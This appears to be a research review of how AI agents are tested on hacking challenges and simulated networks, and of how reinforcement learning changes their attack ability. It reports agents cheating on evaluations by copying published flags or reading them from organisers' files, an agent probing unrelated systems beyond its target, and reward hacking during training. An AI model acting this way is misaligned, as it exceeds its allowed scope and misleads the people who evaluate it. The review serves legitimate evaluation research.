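The choice of models probably explains most of the contrast with Zero Energy. To limit costs, Al-Kaswan and colleagues left out any model that charged more than $5 for a million tokens of input or $10 for a million tokens of output, and half of the ten they chose were open-weight. They describe the ten as a realistic cross-section of what a practitioner might use. They did not test the strongest models available at the time, such as Claude Mythos Preview, which completed AISI's 32-step attack, The Last Ones, in the same month,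 April 2026.

AISI's comparison is more direct evidence of how much the model matters, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on the same network. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra won 12 out of 12, with a 95% Wilson interval of 76% to 100%, so even the lower bound is far above GPT-5.6 Sol's observed success rate of 0%.

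Budgets also differed. Running all ten models on all ten DeepRed challenges costs about $70, or 70 cents per attempt on average. The fastest Zero Energy run cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The difference is smaller for the best DeepRed model, which was also the most expensive, but it is still large.

More steps might not have helped most of the DeepRed agents. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that the agents made most of their progress in the first 20 steps and then got lost, repeating commands that had failed or starting over. Some gained access as an ordinary user and searched for the flag without trying to gain full control. GPT-5.1 Codex Max is a possible exception. It used 57 of its 60 steps on average, so the limit must have cut off many of its attempts.

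The scaffold may also have lowered the agents' scores. All ten models used the same general-purpose scaffold, which makes the comparison among them fair but is weak evidence of how well each could do. GPT-4o's record on InterCode-CTF is a good reason not to treat a model's first score in a shared scaffold as its limit.

*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes an enterprise network whose design had gone through a security review. The network was much harder than a typical CTF machine. CTF players also know that a solution exists, which nobody could guarantee on Zero Energy. Other test conditions favoured the models, which ran with safeguards off and had extra access at the start.

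Neither test had defenders, so their absence doesn't explain the difference between the two results. But it limits what we can conclude from Zero Energy about real companies. An attacker that takes five hours on a network with a security team may set off alarms and lose its access. Al-Kaswan and colleagues also note that CTFs in general don't test whether an attacker can stay hidden.

Real tools also create a risk that a simulator doesn't. In one DeepRed run, the agent kept going after the target machine shut down. It scanned the local network and began probing other systems before the researchers noticed and stopped it. They have since fixed the fault.

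An agent can capture a flag without carrying out the attack, for example by recalling a published solution or guessing (*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, 2026). Recall is less of a worry for Zero Energy, a new network with no planned solution, than for DeepRed, whose challenges all had public write-ups.

None of these scores measures what a model can do without any reinforcement learning. GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra all had RL before release. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra mentions improvements to "our grading during reinforcement learning". The Zero Energy result is evidence that a model can break into a network it has never practised on. But if its developer had used RL to train it on similar attacks, even "no RL in the environment" would be too strong a description.

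## Does a captured flag show that the agent carried out the attack?

A captured flag usually shows that the agent carried out the attack, but not always. In a 2026 audit of 1,056 correct flags, about 73% came after an attack the agent carried out, and agents worked out another 11% by reasoning alone. For the other 16%, the run records supported neither explanation. Most of those flags were in plain view somewhere in the challenge, and very few came from memory or the internet.

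Such an audit can't detect every use of memory, because an agent that remembers a published solution can repeat its steps on the real target, and the record will look like an original attack. Researchers have therefore also tested agents on challenges too new to have published solutions and on rewritten versions of old challenges.

### One string, several sources

A scoring program only compares the submitted string with the correct one. Suppose a flag is behind the login page of a deliberately weak website. One agent exploits the weakness to get past the login and reads the flag. Another finds a copy that the organisers left in a file they handed out. Others look up a published solution, reproduce the flag from training data or guess it. All of them get the same score, although only the first showed the skill the organisers wanted to test. The score doesn't record *flag provenance*, which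 means where a submitted flag came from.

Remembering a solution and looking it up are easy to confuse because both depend on someone having published it. Contamination, the presence of a test's content or solution in a model's training data, happens before the test starts, while a look-up happens during it. Cutting off the agent's internet access therefore prevents look-ups but not contamination.

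### Tracing each flag to its source

In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues examined 1,435 attempts by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The 240 challenges came from Hack The Box, InterCode-CTF, Cybench and CTFTiny. Model costs were limited to $3 per attempt. The researchers excluded 47 attempts they couldn't evaluate. Agents recovered the flag in 1,056 of the remaining 1,388.

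They classified each attempt as follows.

1. Software turns the record of the run into a list of steps in time order. Each step is an action and the output that followed.
2. A language model acting as judge labels each step with a technique and a phase of a penetration test, such as gathering information or exploitation.
3. Software finds where the flag first appeared: in output from the challenge, in an outside source or only in the agent's reasoning.
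4. The judge looks for the first step that genuinely exploited the target.
5. If the challenge revealed the flag after that step, the attempt counts as an executed attack. If the flag appeared without such a step, it counts as exposed.

People judged the 127 cases in which the flag first appeared in the agent's reasoning. The table gives the results, including some counts calculated from the paper's percentages and totals.

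| Source of the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Executed attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| Exposed by the challenge, with no exploit before it | 151 | 14.3% |
| Derived in the agent's reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| Recalled from training | 9 | 0.9% |
| Looked up in an outside source | 8 | 0.8% |
| Leaked by the run's own setup, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

Two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, judged every run separately, partly to check whether a judge favoured agents from its own family. Security researchers then re-judged 92 flags without seeing the models' verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the labels for executed attacks (consistent with 72 of 77) and 86.7% of those for exposed flags (consistent with 13 of 15), though 15 flags is a small sample. If the researchers were right in every disagreement and the same error rates applied to all the flags, about 50 of the 770 labelled as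 executed attacks would be exposures, and about 20 of the 151 labelled as exposures would be attacks. That would lower the main result, the share of executed attacks, only from 73% to 70%.

An exposed flag isn't necessarily a sign of cheating. Milner and colleagues acknowledge that an exploit and a shortcut can look alike on very easy challenges. For example, Honarvar and colleagues identify three InterCode-CTF challenges in which the player only has to run a supplied script, as the instructions suggest. An agent that runs the script solves the challenge as intended without attacking anything. Exposure also depends on what the agent tries, since only five of the 240 challenges exposed the flag to all six models.

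Counting only executed attacks lowers each model's score by what the paper gives as 17.4% to 22.6%. These are almost certainly percentage points, because the totals imply a fall from 76% of runs to 55%. Including flags the agent derived by reasoning gives 64%, which is probably fairer, because an agent that works out a simple cipher in its reasoning has solved the challenge even if it ran no code.

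The share of recovered flags that were unsupported depended much more on the collection of challenges than on the model. It was 8.6% on CTFTiny and 31% on Cybench. Cybench was also the hardest of the four collections, and a typical model recovered 36% of its flags, so even a low score on a hard collection can overstate what the agents did.

In both of the paper's case studies, the agent couldn't reach its target, but the scoring program still counted the challenge as solved. In one, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to download the program that the challenge was about, but it described the challenge as "well-known" and wrote out the correct flag. In the other, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't connect to the target website, so it found a written solution containing the flag in the organisers' public code repository. An easy extra test would be to run each challenge with its target switched off, since any correct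 flag would then have to come from somewhere else.

Other simple checks don't work well. Milner and colleagues searched for suspicious keywords in the command that first revealed the flag. The search matched 28% of executed attacks and 29% of unsupported flags, so it couldn't distinguish between them. An agent may read a file as the last step of a long analysis or find it by luck, and only the earlier steps show which happened.

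### How often agents look up or remember flags

The audit found only 17 flags that agents had recalled or looked up, less than 2% of the total. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found few look-ups when it searched its own past Cybench runs in 2025. GPT-5 had used an online solution three times and o3 once, and CAISI found no other model that succeeded this way. Hamin and Edelman (2025), presenting the results for CAISI, put such cases at 0.3% or more of the runs. Every model guessed at flags on at least one challenge, but no guess was right. CAISI also found that it had accidentally left one solution in a configuration file that agents could read.

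Attempts to cheat are more common than successes. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tried to cheat in tasks that required finding flags.

Look-ups become much more common when agents have a search tool and instructions to use it. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) added web search to D-CIPHER, a scaffold in which one agent plans and others carry out the plan, and tested it on 180 challenges from New York University's contests between 2017 and 2023. The average success rate across three models rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, and their combined number of solved challenges rose from 68 to 130.

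Cheating could account for all the additional challenges that the agents solved with web search. In the records, Lee and colleagues counted 71 cases of cheating. The agent copied the flag in 63 of them and followed a published solution in the other 8. If all 71 were among the 130 solved challenges, the agents solved only 59 without cheating, fewer than they solved without web search. In one run, the agent installed the benchmark's own software package and read the flag from it.

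The prompt made this more likely by requiring the agent to begin with a web search and giving an example plan to research "techniques and solutions" for the type of challenge. Lee and colleagues point out that human players also begin by searching the web. But during a live contest, there is no published solution to the challenge for players to find.

It is easier to test directly whether a model has memorized a flag. In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave models only the description of each reverse-engineering challenge, with no files or tools, and asked for the flag. Claude Opus 4.7 produced the exact flag for 7.4% of the challenges from picoCTF, the high-school contest, which is consistent with 2 out of 27. GPT-5 and an OpenAI Codex model produced none. No model produced an exact flag for the New York University challenges.

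The picoCTF results look worse if partial matches count, because GPT-5's score is then 26%. However, a partial match required only four consecutive characters of the flag. CAISI saw models build guesses from words in the challenge prompt, and such a guess could easily share four characters with the flag even when it was wrong.

None of these checks would catch an agent that remembers the method but not the flag. *CyberEvolver* (2026) describes a simpler audit of successful runs. The agents usually spent many steps inspecting the target and revising their attempts before they submitted anything. That rules out most cases of instant recall, but an agent could still have recognised the challenge, remembered which weakness to look for and spent those steps making the attack work.

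### Challenges with no published solution

The best protection against remembered methods is a challenge that is newer than the model. Lee and colleagues entered agents in five live online contests in July and August 2025. The agents shared one team account, so the public scoreboard showed a single team. A program between the agents and the contest passed on only the first correct flag for each challenge. It also showed each agent only its own progress, so the agents couldn't benefit from one another's solutions.

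Each combination of model and scaffold had up to three attempts at a challenge, with about $3 for each attempt.

| Model | Scaffold | Old challenges, 2017–2023 | Live contests, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 19.4% | 9.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 14.4% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 17.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 12.8% | 5.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 12.2% | 5.1% |
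| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 10.6% | 5.1% |
| Average | | 14.4% | 6.3% |

All six combinations did about twice as well on the old challenges as on the live ones. Contamination is an obvious explanation, because the old challenges and many of their solutions were online well before the models' training data ended. The live challenges may also have been harder.

Lee and colleagues compared the difficulty of the live and old contests using the weights that CTFtime, a website that tracks contests, gives to each event. The median weights were almost identical, at 24.7 for the live contests and 24.8 for the old ones. The average was higher for the live contests, at 39.6 compared with 31.6, because of two demanding events, UIUCTF and SekaiCTF.

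SekaiCTF was unusually hard and lowered the live average, but it can't explain most of the gap. Five of the six combinations didn't appear in its ranking, presumably because they solved nothing. The published percentages imply 176 live challenges, 37 of them from SekaiCTF. Without that contest, the live average would be at most about 8%, still well below 14.4%.

The weights are a crude measure, though. They depend on who took part, how teams placed and how the community voted, and each weight applies to a whole event. Organisers in 2025 also knew that players had chatbots, so some may have tried to write challenges a chatbot couldn't solve, which nobody had a reason to do in 2017.

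Lee and colleagues also tried telling the D-CIPHER agents not to use "any pre-trained knowledge" about the old challenges. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash together then solved 35 of 360, down from 49. The researchers took this as a sign that contamination explained part of the original success. This is weak evidence, because a language model can't disregard selected parts of its training on request, and the instruction may have discouraged it from using ordinary security knowledge. The drop could also be due to chance, since it is 3.9 percentage points with a standard error of about 2.4 if the runs are independent.

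Contamination probably explains some of the gap, but this experiment can't show how much. Lee and colleagues call their analysis "suggestive rather than conclusive". Memorized flags are an unlikely cause, since in the *Reveree* results newer models couldn't reproduce a single exact flag from the same university's challenges. If contamination did help, it was more likely through memorized methods.

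### Rewriting old challenges

Another test for memorisation is to change how a challenge looks while keeping its solution. An agent that understands the challenge should still solve it, but one that relies on recognising it may not.

Honarvar and colleagues wrote software that does this for challenges based on Python programs. They took 14 challenges from InterCode-CTF and two from Cybench, and made 24 versions of each, including the original. Thirteen configurations of nine models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, tried every version five times. Each version's solution rate therefore comes from 1,040 runs across the 16 challenges.

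| Change to the program | Solved |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| New names for variables, functions and classes | 97.3% |
| Irrelevant comments | 97.0% |
| Redundant conditions | 95.1% |
| Redundant functions | 94.3% |
| Redundant loops | 88.5% |
| Comments, conditions, functions and loops together | 64.0% |
| The same combination with new names | 55.7% |
| An obfuscation tool, which encrypts text and compresses the code | 28.4% |

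The original score is high because the researchers chose challenges that strong models could already solve. Renaming everything made almost no difference, so the models weren't relying on familiar names. Adding one kind of clutter lowered the score only a little, but combining all four kinds lowered it a lot, even though the researchers kept the combined version to about the same length as the others.

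The 28.4% solution rate for the obfuscation tool is inflated by the three challenges in which the player only has to run a script. Nearly every model solved these, however unreadable the code was. Without them, the rate is about 12%.

These failures are also evidence that the models had not memorised the flags. The changes did not alter the programs' behaviour or the task descriptions, so a model that had memorised a flag could have submitted it without reading the code. But 97.9% of failed runs ended because the agent used up its 200,000-token allowance, and only 1.1% ended with three wrong flags. On the version with all four kinds of clutter, agents used almost twice as many tools as on the original, mostly to search for the relevant lines. A larger allowance might have raised the scores considerably.

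Agents did worse in *Reveree* after much lighter changes. Benkraouda and colleagues renamed challenges or paraphrased their descriptions by hand, left the programs untouched, and reran each model on the challenges it had already solved. On picoCTF, no model lost more than 5% of its solutions. On the New York University challenges, Claude Opus 4.7 lost 7.7% after either change, while GPT-5 lost 30% after the renaming and 25% after the paraphrasing.

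Part of that loss would probably have happened even if the challenges had stayed the same. The comparison starts at 100% because it includes only challenges that the model had solved before, some of them perhaps by luck. An agent that solves a challenge in 80% of attempts will fail about one rerun in five, even when nothing has changed. Benkraouda and colleagues report no rerun of the unchanged challenges, so it's hard to say how much of the loss came from the new names and descriptions. The samples are also small, since a 30% loss is consistent with failing 6 challenges out of 20.

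Memory alone also doesn't explain the *Reveree* results. The models recalled some picoCTF flags and none from New York University, yet their performance fell more on the New York University challenges. This is probably because those challenges are harder, so the models solve them less consistently.

### Common flaws in the tests

Many studies record too little to show where a flag came from. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed 19 papers on 18 attack systems built around language models. All the papers reported whether the agent succeeded, but they analyzed intermediate steps for only six of the systems. About half recorded how many commands the agent ran. Every paper included some discussion of errors, always by the people who had built the system.

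Test machines can also have more ways in than the researchers know about. Several studies used machines designed to train human testers, which have many weaknesses and are often incompletely documented. Happe and Cito had this problem with the machine in their 2023 experiment. Language models kept taking the same easy routes, so the researchers later built a separate machine for each kind of weakness. The agents' successes on the original machine were real attacks but showed only a few skills.

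Studies in the review ran each model between one and six times, with a median of five, and Happe and Cito recommend at least five. Five runs are enough to expose large inconsistencies, but not to measure reliability on a single challenge. If an agent succeeds in all five, the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate is 57% to 100%.

Newer tests collect more evidence. *CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) has agents label each finding as, for example, an untested hypothesis or a working exploit. A judge then compares the agent's path with a reference solution. This method gives credit for partial progress and makes an unsupported flag easier to spot, though it could undervalue an agent that finds a valid route missing from the reference solution.

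Happe and Cito expect every public test to end up in training data eventually. They recommend changing usernames, machine names, passwords and file paths each time the test runs, so that details a model has memorized no longer work. They also suggest adding canaries, which are unique strings placed in the test and its documentation. If a model can reproduce the string, its training data probably included the test.

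### Could a model remember a simulator?

NetSecGame has no flag to copy or guess, and an attacker can win only by making legal moves. A win therefore always shows that the agent carried out the abstract attack, though the agent may have remembered the moves rather than worked them out.

The simulator was new in 2023, so GPT-4 can't have memorized anything about it. Later models might have, because the code and prompts have been public since then. For the full prompt used by their 2026 ReAct agent, Lukáš and colleagues refer readers to the appendix of an earlier paper. The agent runs on gpt-oss-120b, whose training data may have included that prompt and the researchers' discussion of what worked.

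A model could have learned from its training data the rules, the best order for the five actions, the usual layout of clients and servers, and how the defender works. The prompt already contains the rules and the order. Knowing the layout and how the defender works would give the model an advantage, because it could go straight to the servers and avoid the moves most likely to get it caught.

The addresses and the location of the right data changed in every 2023 game, so a model couldn't have learned them from its training data, and a memorised list of moves would have won only by luck. An attacker who knew the location would also have needed only five moves, but GPT-4's wins took about as many moves as a thorough search.

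Memorisation is a more serious concern in CyberBattleSim. *DefenderBench* describes the simulator as having a fixed layout and a set of weaknesses on each machine, and the simulator's code was public two years before the 2023 experiment. A model that had memorised the chain scenario could repeat the whole attack.

GPT-4 didn't play as if it had memorised the chain. It declared victory in early runs with one machine still to take, and it needed nine extra moves to win. Llama 3.3 70B played the chain almost perfectly, but that isn't good evidence of memorisation either, because the model did badly on ToyCTF, whose layout is just as public.

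## What does reinforcement learning of the model itself add?

A language model trained without reinforcement learning at any stage can probably win in NetSecGame if it is first trained to imitate good play. Whether such a model can solve CTF challenges is still unknown, because no one seems to have tested this directly. When researchers applied RL to small models on security tasks, the models became much more reliable, mostly on kinds of task they could already solve occasionally.

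### Exams and web forms

OpenAI gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams before and after its human-feedback training. It reports an average score of 73.7% before and 74.0% after, and concludes that the training did not substantially change what the model could do. Some individual scores changed more, with a chemistry olympiad paper rising from 51.7% to 63.3% and SAT mathematics falling from 91.4% to 86.2%.

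Multiple-choice questions are a poor test of whether a model can carry out an attack, because the model only has to pick a letter from the options supplied. OpenAI also notes that it could not compare the two versions fairly on free-response questions, because its method probably favours a model that follows instructions. The agent loop also favours such a model.

*Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (2023) comes closest to a direct test, using web tasks. It compares the original GPT-3 with a version tuned to follow instructions and with gpt-3.5-turbo, which also had human-feedback training. Without instruction tuning, GPT-3 struggled to complete the tasks. The paper suggests that better prompts might have helped, since GPT-3 seemed to understand web code and reason about it well enough. Developers can teach instruction-following by supervised training alone, so GPT-3's poor result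 is not evidence that an agent needs RL.

Tests of this kind are rare even outside security. *APTBench* (2025) describes itself as the first benchmark built to measure models' potential as agents straight after pre-training, and it does not cover attacks.

### Models that learned by imitation

Hackphyr is the best evidence on the strict question. Rigaki and colleagues made it by supervised fine-tuning of Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,641 questions and answers about NetSecGame. Most of the examples teach the model to read the state, apply the rules and write valid actions. Only 113 show good moves, which the team took from GPT-4's games in the small scenario, keeping only those that had changed the state.

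Zephyr's developers at Hugging Face trained Mistral 7B, a pre-trained model, to imitate a stronger model's answers and then used direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO adjusts the weights so that the better of two recorded answers becomes more likely than the worse one. The model makes no attempts of its own and receives no reward, so DPO is not reinforcement learning in the usual sense, although developers use it as a substitute for RLHF.

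The table gives win rates with a limit of 100 moves.

| Scenario | Zephyr | Hackphyr | GPT-4 | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, no defender | 30.5% | 94.0% | 100% | 41.0% |
| Full, no defender | 23.7% | 89.1% | 100% | 31.2% |
| Three subnets, no defender | 1.8% | 50.3% | 82.4% | 4.9% |
| Small, defender | 3.0% | 59.8% | 83.3% | 3.8% |
| Full, defender | 3.3% | 44.0% | 53.3% | 2.7% |
| Three subnets, defender | 0.6% | 23.3% | 36.4% | 0.1% |

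Without a defender, Zephyr did worse than random play before the extra training. The 94% afterwards is somewhat inflated, because the team also used the small scenario to choose among 16 training settings. The three-subnet scenario is harder because the attacker has to take over a server in one subnet before it can reach the servers in another, which takes at least eight moves. None of the training examples came from that layout, but Hackphyr still won half of its games there, while the Q-learning agent won none.

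So a model can win these games without being trained with RL itself. But this one learned mostly from examples written by GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and Anthropic's Claude, and at least the first two were trained with RL. A person could presumably have written 113 sensible moves too, so using RL-trained models seems more convenient than necessary.

In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen3 models to imitate successful attempts at CTF challenges. They packaged 658 old challenges so that agents could attempt them automatically, then ran two large models on them, sometimes with hints from published solutions. They kept at most two attempts per challenge that captured the flag, 486 in total, and removed the hints before training.

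| Model | Average before | Average after | InterCode-CTF before | InterCode-CTF after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 13.3% | 18.9% | 41.8% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 20.1% | 25.7% | 60.4% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 22.0% | 31.9% | 65.9% | 83.5% |

The averages cover InterCode-CTF, the New York University challenges and Cybench. The largest gain is 9.9 percentage points, and about half of it comes from the school-level challenges in InterCode-CTF. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* cites a gain of 11.6 points, probably from an earlier version of the paper. The 32B model scored slightly higher than both its teachers, which averaged 30.3% and 24.5%. This is possible because it learned only from their successes, some of which depended on the hints.

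CTF-Dojo can't show whether language models can solve offensive security challenges without any RL, because RL had already influenced its starting models. Zhuo and colleagues don't describe how those models were trained, but Alibaba's Qwen team had used RL on the 32B model and trained the two smaller ones to imitate larger Qwen3 models.

The supervised method also resembles RL, because keeping only the attempts that captured a flag amounts to giving each attempt a reward of 1 or 0 and learning from the 1s. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* points out that nobody checks how the agent got the flag before the record is used for training. If the agent stumbled on an exposed flag, a model trained on that record would learn the shortcut.

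### How a reward changes the model

Much of the recent RL on security tasks uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or something very similar. The model attempts one challenge several times, a program scores every attempt, and training favours the attempts that beat the group's average. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) gives the central formula:

A_i = ( r_i − mean(r) ) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. A_i is called the advantage. Training makes an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

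Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács used GRPO in *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*. An attempt earned 1.0 for the right flag, 0.5 for code that ran without an error, 0.2 for a valid request to run code and 0.1 for an answer in the right format. Suppose one of eight attempts earns all four rewards, four run working code but end with a wrong flag in the right format, and three only make a valid request before their code crashes. The eight total rewards have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

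| Kind of attempt | Number | Reward | Advantage | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right flag | 1 | 1.8 | +2.2 | 12.5% | 16.9% |
| Working code, wrong flag | 4 | 0.8 | +0.2 | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| Code crashes | 3 | 0.2 | −1.0 | 37.5% | 26.4% |

The last column simplifies the model to a choice among the three kinds of attempt. Each kind has a score z, and its probability is proportional to e^z. With a step size of 1, the update adds to each score the sum of that kind's advantages divided by eight, so the scores change by +0.275, +0.1 and −0.375. A real update spreads much smaller changes over the model's weights, but it shifts the probabilities in the same direction.

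If the successful attempt had also ended with a wrong flag, five attempts would earn 0.8 and three would earn 0.2, and the advantage of a tidy failure would rise from 0.2 to about 0.77. The model would mostly learn to earn the format and syntax rewards without finding the flag. Muzsai and colleagues saw this happen on harder challenges because the models so rarely found the right flag. The researchers therefore trained only on easy challenges. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, none beats the average and the model learns nothing from the group.

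### What RL added on security tasks

Muzsai and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B for about 250 steps on generated puzzles, each with a new key and flag. After training, the model solved 88% of the test challenges at least once in eight tries. It solved only 24% of them in at least five of the eight tries, so it could solve most challenges, but not reliably.

It is less clear how much the model improved. The tables give a starting score of 10%, but the introduction gives 35%. The 10% seems to cover test challenges of every difficulty, whereas the text describes the later scores as results on the easy ones, so 35% may be the fair baseline. The training record also supports the higher figure. At the start of training, about one attempt in ten succeeded on easy challenges. At that rate, the model could solve as few as 10% of challenges in eight tries only if it solved the same few every time,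 and it didn't. The gain is therefore probably closer to 53 percentage points than 78, but still large.

The skill carried over only partly to other challenges. On picoCTF, the best versions solved 18% of 120 challenges in eight tries, up from 7% or 10% (the paper gives both figures). This result is better than it sounds, because 95 of the challenges came with files the agent couldn't handle well. The version trained without hints, which had been the most dependable on the generated puzzles, reached only 8%.

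*unix-ctf* (Bradway, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2026) had a similar problem. It trained Qwen3 8B to find flags hidden using unusual features of the operating system, then tested the model on InterCode-CTF and on 15 hiding techniques left out of training.

| Training | New hiding techniques | InterCode-CTF |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 11.6% | 23% |
| RL | 27.6% | 32% |
| Short supervised stage, then RL | 43.6% | 23% |

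The version that did best on techniques close to its training did not improve on the outside test. Bradway and colleagues trained each version only once, and a difference between 23 and 32 solved tasks out of 100 could be luck. Zhuo and colleagues used a different scaffold and twice as many turns and got 41.8% from the same untuned model on nearly the same tasks, so the scaffold apparently mattered more than the RL.

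Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) report the strongest result in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*. Their agent starts with an ordinary account on a Linux machine and must gain full control of it within 20 rounds, where a round is one reply from the model and the actions it requests. They trained an instruction-tuned Qwen3 model with only 4 billion parameters, first on 2,000 recorded successes by a larger model and then with RL. During RL, a success earned +1 and a failure −1, with a bonus of at most 0.1 for finishing quickly and a penalty of 0.05 for an unusable reply. The test had 12 scenarios with ten runs each.

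| Model | Successes in 120 runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 49 | 40.8% |
| After supervised training | 95 | 79.2% |
| After RL as well | 112 | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 120 | 100% |

*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) concludes that RL on checkable results produces the strongest gains in this field. These numbers don't really support that, since supervised training added 38 percentage points and RL added 14. But RL had less room to improve, because supervised training had already removed 46 of the 71 failures. RL removed 17 of the remaining 25, so each stage removed about two thirds of the failures it started with.

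The gains from RL were uneven. In two scenarios the supervised model often ran out of rounds, because it tested too few passwords or didn't finish a longer attack in time. It succeeded in five of ten runs in one and four of ten in the other, and RL raised both to ten. All eight remaining failures came from the one family of weakness kept out of training, an escape from a container to the machine that hosts it. RL raised the model's successes there from zero to two in ten. Gemma 4 31B, a larger model with none of this training, succeeded every time, so the small model probably lacked the background knowledge.

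RL also had drawbacks. When the team added a bonus for using fewer rounds, the agents often tried familiar attacks before looking for evidence that they would work. By the end of training, their success rate had fallen from 90% to 75% on separate validation scenarios but stayed high on the training scenarios.

All three studies trained models on tasks closely related to their main test tasks, so they are examples of RL in the environment. The effect of a developer's general-purpose training is harder to determine. In *Feyospace-v1* (2026), comparisons within model families show that extra training for coding sometimes clearly improves CTF scores and sometimes substantially lowers them.

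The two kinds of RL are also beginning to overlap. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how a developer used RL to train its model to reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software, which the paper describes as a basic skill for CTF challenges. A model trained this way can attempt a CTF challenge for the first time after extensive reward-based practice at similar tasks.

### New abilities or better odds?

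The uneven gains fit one side of a wider dispute. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current RL on checkable answers makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but adds no new ones. They measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. It is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over all problems, the same formula applied earlier to repeated tries on InterCode-CTF, with a separate p for each problem.

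Before RL, a model might solve challenge A in 10% of attempts and challenge B in 2%. After RL, it might solve A in 80% of attempts and never solve B.

| Attempts | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 40% |
| 8 | 36% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is far better on a single attempt but clearly worse over 128, because RL has concentrated its attempts on methods that work for A. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. The trained models' solutions were also ones to which the base model already assigned high probability. Training a model to imitate a stronger one, by contrast, improved its results at every number of attempts.

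Several replies appeared within months. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and reported that it solved problems its starting model had failed on every attempt. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) objected to the measure because a model that guesses often enough can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. When they also required correct reasoning, the RL-trained models did better. Yue and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection by reading the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest problems it had solved in one set. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of those problems.

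As its title indicates, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite for training with a curriculum, which orders problems so that the model gets hard ones only after it can solve easier ones.

The guessing objection is weaker for CTF challenges, since a random flag is practically impossible to guess, though an agent can still find an exposed one. The number of attempts is a bigger issue, because Muzsai and colleagues stopped at eight, which is too few to tell the two views apart. If the untrained model solves a challenge in 2% of attempts, most sets of eight will contain no solution, but the model has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. The failures in Normann's study fit Yue's view better, and Normann and colleagues suggest that RL tends to amplify what the model learned in pre-training. However, their study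 covers only one family of weaknesses and one small model.

Yue and colleagues also limit their claim. They tested mostly single answers to set problems, and they name repeated interaction with an environment as one thing that might let RL go further. A security agent interacts this way, and each action can reveal something the model could not have known beforehand.

### Long attacks with rare rewards

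Suppose an attack has 20 steps, the agent gets each one right 80% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. The whole attack succeeds with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. If GRPO samples attempts in groups of eight and rewards only complete success, every attempt will fail in about 91% of groups, and GRPO will learn nothing from those groups.

If RL only makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, it should stall on attacks that the starting model never completes. More computing power would then help little unless the developer first demonstrated such attacks to the model or rewarded partial progress. But RL could still greatly increase the success rate of attacks that occasionally work. For a 20-step attack, raising the reliability of each step from 80% to 95% would raise the overall success rate from 1.2% to 36%, even if the model learned no new techniques.

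If RL can create abilities, enough training should produce attacks that the starting model would not complete in any realistic number of attempts. The model would learn in stages, with success on short attacks making longer ones possible.

Both sides can accept that models learn poorly from a rare final reward. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that sparse rewards make RL for long tasks collapse or stall. The security studies all work around this problem. Bradway and colleagues hide eight flags in each container instead of one, Normann and colleagues begin with recorded successes, and *Mastermind* (2026) gives graded feedback at milestones on the way to reproducing a vulnerability. *Trident* (2026) uses rewards that the environment can check in network simulators with active defenders, which is closer to the 2023 experiment.

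A base model that needs 128 attempts to match a trained one is a reasonable substitute in a CTF challenge, where failure wastes only time and money, but a poor one in a network where the first failed attempt may lead to detection. On both views, RL improves reliability on the first attempt, so it should be more useful against a defender than it appears from CTF scores.

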